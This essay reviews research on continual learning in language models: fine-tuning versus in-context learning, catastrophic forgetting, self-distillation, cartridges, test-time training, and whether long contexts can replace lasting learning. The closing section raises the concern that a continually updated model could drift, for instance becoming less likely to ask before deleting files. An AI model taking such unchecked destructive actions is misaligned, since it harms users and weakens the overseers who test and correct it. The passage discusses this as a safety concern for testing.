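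Some details of the experiment limit how far the result extends. The team put only an eighth of the articles into the context, because the articles overlapped and longer contexts caused interference. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made learning in context much less accurate. On some kinds of question, a smaller version of the model did worse in context than after fine-tuning. All the models came from one family.

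The most useful finding may be that developers can largely close the gap by fine-tuning on text the model writes itself. Before fine-tuning, the team had a model restate each sentence and draw conclusions from it. For example, it could derive "glon are less dangerous than femp" from "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched or beat learning in context in most tests. So the weights can hold the reversed fact, but training on the original sentence alone doesn't reliably teach it.

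### What fine-tuning does better

Given many examples, a model often learns a pattern more thoroughly through fine-tuning than in context. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial languages that no model could have been trained on before. A grammar of nested rules generates strings of symbols. One rule, for instance, replaces a placeholder with either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The team gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in the context or as training data for 50 rounds of fine-tuning. A model passed if it gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with small errors.

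Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the language used for training, although a few models did nearly as well in context. On altered versions of that language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the altered version was close to the original. In-context results varied a lot between models and depended on which symbols the language used, while fine-tuning brought all the models to a similar level.

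This is compatible with the reversal results, because recognising a valid string requires learning a pattern from a thousand examples, while reversing a fact requires using a single sentence flexibly. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they taught a made-up mathematical procedure. In context, a few examples worked about as well as many, while fine-tuning did worse with few examples but kept improving as more were added.

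Ghosh and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Some gave one method more examples or a larger model, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single round. Their own study covers models of up to 13 billion weights. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones but no better from fine-tuning, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller for the best current models.

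Model size and training also affected the results of older experiments. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* reports that transformers trained on simple artificial data tended to learn rules in their weights, but handled new cases in context by their similarity to the examples. Models trained on ordinary language also followed rules in context, and larger ones did so more. Results from tiny models are therefore a poor guide to what a coding agent can learn from its session.

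### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning can erase earlier abilities because the same weights serve many purposes. For example, suppose a model has two weights, *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1, and it multiplies each weight by its input and adds the results. For the input (1, 1), it correctly gives 2. If training then teaches it to give 3 for the input (1, 0), gradient descent raises *w*₁ to 3, because only *w*₁ affects that answer. The model now gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

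This is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting. The model had enough capacity for both facts, since *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would fit both, but it was trained only on the new one. Replay, which mixes old examples into the training data, would lead it to that solution. But for a large language model, replay means keeping and repeating samples from every earlier stage of training, and the amount grows as the model learns more.

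In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to avoid replay by changing only weights that the old knowledge hardly uses. Suppose the new input in the example also used a third weight, *w*₃ = 0, that the old input didn't. Raising *w*₃ to 2 would give the new answer, 1 + 2 = 3, and leave the old answer at 2.

Their model has a memory layer with a million slots, each holding a set of weights, and every token uses only a few slots. Training works as follows:

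1. It counts how often the new material uses each slot.
2. It lowers the score of slots that general text also uses. The score is the slot's share of all uses in the new material, multiplied by log((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)), where *n* of *N* batches of general text use the slot.
3. It updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves all the other weights alone.

With 1,000 batches of general text, the logarithm is 4.6 for a slot that nine batches use and 0.001 for one that 999 use. The update therefore falls almost entirely on slots that matter for the new material.

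The team taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 quiz facts, one after another, and measured its score on a set of general questions. The score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by 11% with sparse updates, though the model learned just as many new facts.

The comparison used a small model, and learning single facts in sequence is one of the hardest cases because each update has so little variety. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to models after pretraining. It also found little forgetting, but the best balance between learning and retention depended on the task.

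Larger models forget less, partly because updates for different tasks overlap less in wider networks. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. A network can also retain old knowledge that no longer shows in its output, and a little retraining of the last layers may bring it back.

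### Training a model to act as if it had read the text

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a text. Context distillation teaches it to behave as it would with the text in its context, and then takes the text away. The same model usually plays both parts. The "teacher" has the text, the "student" doesn't, and training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's. For each token, the quantity to reduce is

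KL(*p*_teacher ‖ *p*_student) = Σ *p*_teacher × ln(*p*_teacher / *p*_student)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. RECAP uses the same measure of difference to train summaries.

Suppose a project's memory file gives "make check" as the test command. With the file, the model starts its command with "make" 95% of the time and "pytest" 3% of the time. Without it, the figures are 5% and 90%. The remaining probability goes to other commands in both cases. The KL divergence from the prediction with the file to the one without it is about 2.7 nats. If training raises "make" to 90% and lowers "pytest" to 5% without the file, the divergence drops to about 0.02 nats, and the agent no longer needs the note. Training changes little where the file doesn't affect the prediction.

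Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the student write the answers used in training. This trains the student on its own mistakes and keeps it closer to its normal behaviour than copying somebody else's answers would. One test used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the 7-billion-weight model had not been trained on. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, didn't name the event.

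| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in the context | 91 | 100 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as putting the right article in the context. This is a demanding comparison, because real agents have to find the article first. Training on the articles alone barely worked. A model evidently has to be trained to use new facts before it can answer questions about them.

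In a second experiment, the team trained one model on chemistry questions, then on using software tools, then on medical questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill when it moved on to the next, while with self-distillation it kept all three. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long to train. Its results also depend on how well the teacher learns in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion.

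Self-distillation has not eliminated forgetting either. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same type and size on chemistry questions from the same collection. Its average score on six general tests fell by 4.5 points with self-distillation and by 6.6 points when it was trained to copy answers written by the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues had found no significant loss with self-distillation on the same six tests, so the amount of forgetting evidently depends on the settings as well as the method.

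The newer method reduced the loss to 1.4 points by letting the teacher write some of the tokens in the student's answers. Suppose the student has to describe a company's marketing team and begins "Marketing team is". The teacher, which has the company memo in its context, would name the leaders next. The student doesn't have the memo, so it writes something generic, and after a few more generic words even the teacher has little to correct. The program therefore compares their predictions at every token and lets the teacher write the next one when the difference is large. On three tests, the method reached nearly the same accuracy as self-distillation with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens.

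In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model extracts lessons from its own past solutions and then trains them into its weights. Small models also benefited from being trained on a larger model's lessons, but they did worse when the same lessons were put in their contexts instead. This is some evidence that a weaker model can't make good use of a stronger model's notes, a question that the tests of memory files left open.

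### Cartridges

Developers can also leave the weights alone and train the KV cache. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replace the cache of a long document with a much smaller one, which they train in advance:

1. The program splits the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. With one chunk at a time in its context, the model writes questions about it and answers them.
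3. Training adjusts the small cache until the model predicts the same answers with it as with the chunk.
4. In use, the server loads the small cache, called a cartridge, in place of the document.

The second step is essential. When a cartridge was trained only to predict the document, the model could recite it almost perfectly but did badly on other requests. Cartridges trained on questions the model wrote itself matched the full document's results on average while using 38.6 times less memory. They also worked for text longer than the context window. A model with a 128,000-token window learned to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook. It translated better than it did with the part of the book that fitted in its context.

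Since the weights don't change, removing a cartridge restores the original model exactly. Even the largest cartridge, while loaded, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 54.7% to 54.3%. Storing the document in a LoRA of similar size lowered it to 45.3%. But training a cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights took about half an hour on eight data-centre GPUs, so a cartridge is worth making only for a document that people use repeatedly.

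Interference returns when several cartridges are loaded at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues could combine two that they had trained separately. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, tested 20 cartridges, one for each patient's medical records, using multiple-choice questions about the patients. The model answered 73.6% correctly with only the right patient's cartridge loaded but 26.0% with all 20, which was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no records at all. When they trained the cartridges together, sometimes loading others alongside each one, the score with all 20 loaded was 77.8%.

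How far a document can shrink depends on its content. On the medical records, cartridges a hundredth of the original length still scored 77.3%, compared with 87.4% for the full record. On company reports full of figures, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the full report to 45.0% at a twentieth of the length and 23.0% at a hundredth. The questions a model wrote about these reports tended to cover the commentary and miss the tables. Hardalov and colleagues improved coverage by having a larger model write 20 questions at a time, but exact numbers remain hard to compress, as in the web-address test.

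### Models that train while they read

In the formula for an agent's calls, the context had a time index and the weights had none. Test-time training gives the weights one. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have a model treat the text it is reading as training data. It predicts each token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and after every batch of about 1,000 tokens changes its weights:

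*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η*g*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢ is the average gradient of the prediction error over the batch, and η is the step size. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so any information from earlier tokens has to come from the updated weights. Before release, the developers train the initial weights so that the model predicts well after its updates.

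In models with 3 billion weights, prediction improved with longer contexts as much as it did with full attention, and the model ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But this method compresses early text instead of storing it, so it could lose an exact rule from the first page. Prediction error is an average over all tokens, and losing one rule would barely change it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the same basic idea to cases where a model has the evidence in its context but fails to use it.

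To prevent forgetting, Tandon and colleagues update only the last quarter of the network and keep a second, fixed set of weights beside each part that changes. The model also starts each new text from the same initial weights. This protects old knowledge, but it makes the learning as temporary as a context unless someone saves the changed weights.

Hope, a design from Google researchers, updates different parts of the network at different rates so that it retains some of what it reads for longer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang from its context. An ordinary model lost most of its Manchu after it was given the Kalamang material. A version of Hope with three update rates did almost as well on both languages as when it learned only one. The models tested had at most about 8 billion weights, and it isn't known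 whether the method works as well in much larger ones.

### Can context replace lasting learning?

Continual learning means continuing to gain knowledge and skill during use, and retaining them. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues that models can't learn on the job as people do. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, this is the first reason he gives for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading labs do. The essay compares current models to patients who can't form new memories and rely on diaries.

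The evidence supports Patel more on skill than on facts. A new employee learns facts and becomes more skilled with experience. Memory files can carry facts into an agent's next session, but in the studies of instruction files, notes rarely made an agent better at solving problems. Agents on *Continual Learning Bench* did improve with experience, but only modestly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that pretraining, reinforcement learning and long contexts may be enough. On this view, a million tokens can hold most of what a model has to learn about a particular job, so learning that lasts beyond the session would add little. The newest models' near-perfect retrieval scores and long successful runs support this view, but the context window has stayed near a million tokens for almost three years, which weakens the case.

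A longer window wouldn't remove all the interference either. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* proves that in its simplified models, more examples reduce random error but not the conflict between tasks. With the two conflicting slopes described earlier, a thousand copies of the same examples would give the same wrong average. The proof covers only linear attention, but Manchu and Kalamang also interfered with each other in a model with standard attention.

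*In-context learning presupposes context engineering*, a reply to Amodei, instead objects that a model can learn from its context only if someone or something has found the right material and put it there. As a company uses an agent, it improves the agent's prompts, search rules and tests, and those improvements last. So lasting learning still happens under Amodei's proposal, but in the system around the model.

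The essay *When Memories Get Good* calls this approach "prosaic continual learning". In its plan, the agent finishes each task by writing short memories that stay in every later context and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's invented example, half of a million-token window is for the current task and half is for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each would fill the memory half in 50 days. By then a better model may be available to condense the notes. If the agent can manage with 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days.

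The space may not run out, but rereading that many notes at every call would be expensive, as the earlier example of crowded notes showed. The best argument for the plan may be that a new model can use its predecessor's notes directly, whereas a company that has trained its knowledge into the weights must repeat the training for every new release.

The essay also suggests training models to write better notes. After a task, the model would write notes for a fresh copy to use on another task, usually a similar one, sometimes an unrelated one and very occasionally the same one. The reward would depend on the fresh copy's success, with a penalty for long notes. Nobody has reported testing this exact scheme, but *CompactionRL* used a similar method to improve summaries within a session. The essay concedes that gains in general ability would still come only with the next model.

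Critics of relying on context think this concedes the main point. They think continual learning includes acquiring new ways of thinking, as well as keeping track of information. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, started with random weights and reached expert level by playing against itself and changing those weights after each round of games. When a language model is in use, only its context changes. That may be enough to imitate a few steps of training, as in the regression example, but the critics doubt that it could imitate millions. They predict that a model given a textbook on a truly new science could not criticise the field or build on it.

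Some results support their view. In the *EdgeBench* runs, agents gained little in the second six hours, and models did worst on CL-bench when they had to infer a law from data or reason about a simulated environment. The Kalamang result is at least partial evidence against it, since a model learned to translate from a language it hardly knew. But the model already knew other languages, so the task wasn't entirely new in kind. No experiment has yet let agents build up notes, programs and tools for years and measured what they could then do. An agent that writes itself a new tool also gains an ability without changing its weights, and the argument about imitating training steps doesn't account for that.

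*What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that the largest remaining gap is in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up another quickly, while a language model often learns a new field less efficiently than its vast training would suggest. But the essay also notes that language models have begun to produce new insights, so slow learning doesn't rule out original work.

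The answer may be to combine the two kinds of learning. A system could keep notes and records while it works, look them up when needed, and later train the useful ones into its weights. *Latent learning* (2025) gives a reason to keep the records even after that training. Stored episodes allow more flexible use of past experience, while learning in the weights tends to stay tied to the form the experience took. The paper is named after experiments in which rats exploring a maze learned things that were useless at the time but helped them later.

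### Testing a model that keeps changing

A model whose weights change during use would also be harder to test for safety. In her talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model. If a company's copy learns something new every night, Monday's safety test results may no longer apply to the copy running on Friday. If a thousand customers each had their own copy, the provider would have a thousand diverging models to test.

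The experiments with small models show that training can cause unintended changes in behaviour. Training on chemistry lowered scores on unrelated tests. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' models began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text, because the teacher model had been given one. Those side effects were easy to notice, but it might be harder to notice if training made a model less likely to ask before deleting files.

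Notes can also change an agent's behaviour, and a bad note can do harm in every later session. But people can read a memory file, compare it with an earlier version and delete the bad note.

In the other half of the talk, Chan was more hopeful about forgetting. Chan and colleagues have been testing whether in-context learning can reduce it. If a model can tell from its context which task it is working on, training may be able to direct each update at the weights that matter for that task.

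A provider could avoid much of the testing problem by updating the weights in batches, testing each new version before release, and giving all its users the same one. This would also keep the cost of serving low. It would suit recent news or a new programming library, but not one developer's rule about generated files, which other users don't need and the developer may want to delete next month.
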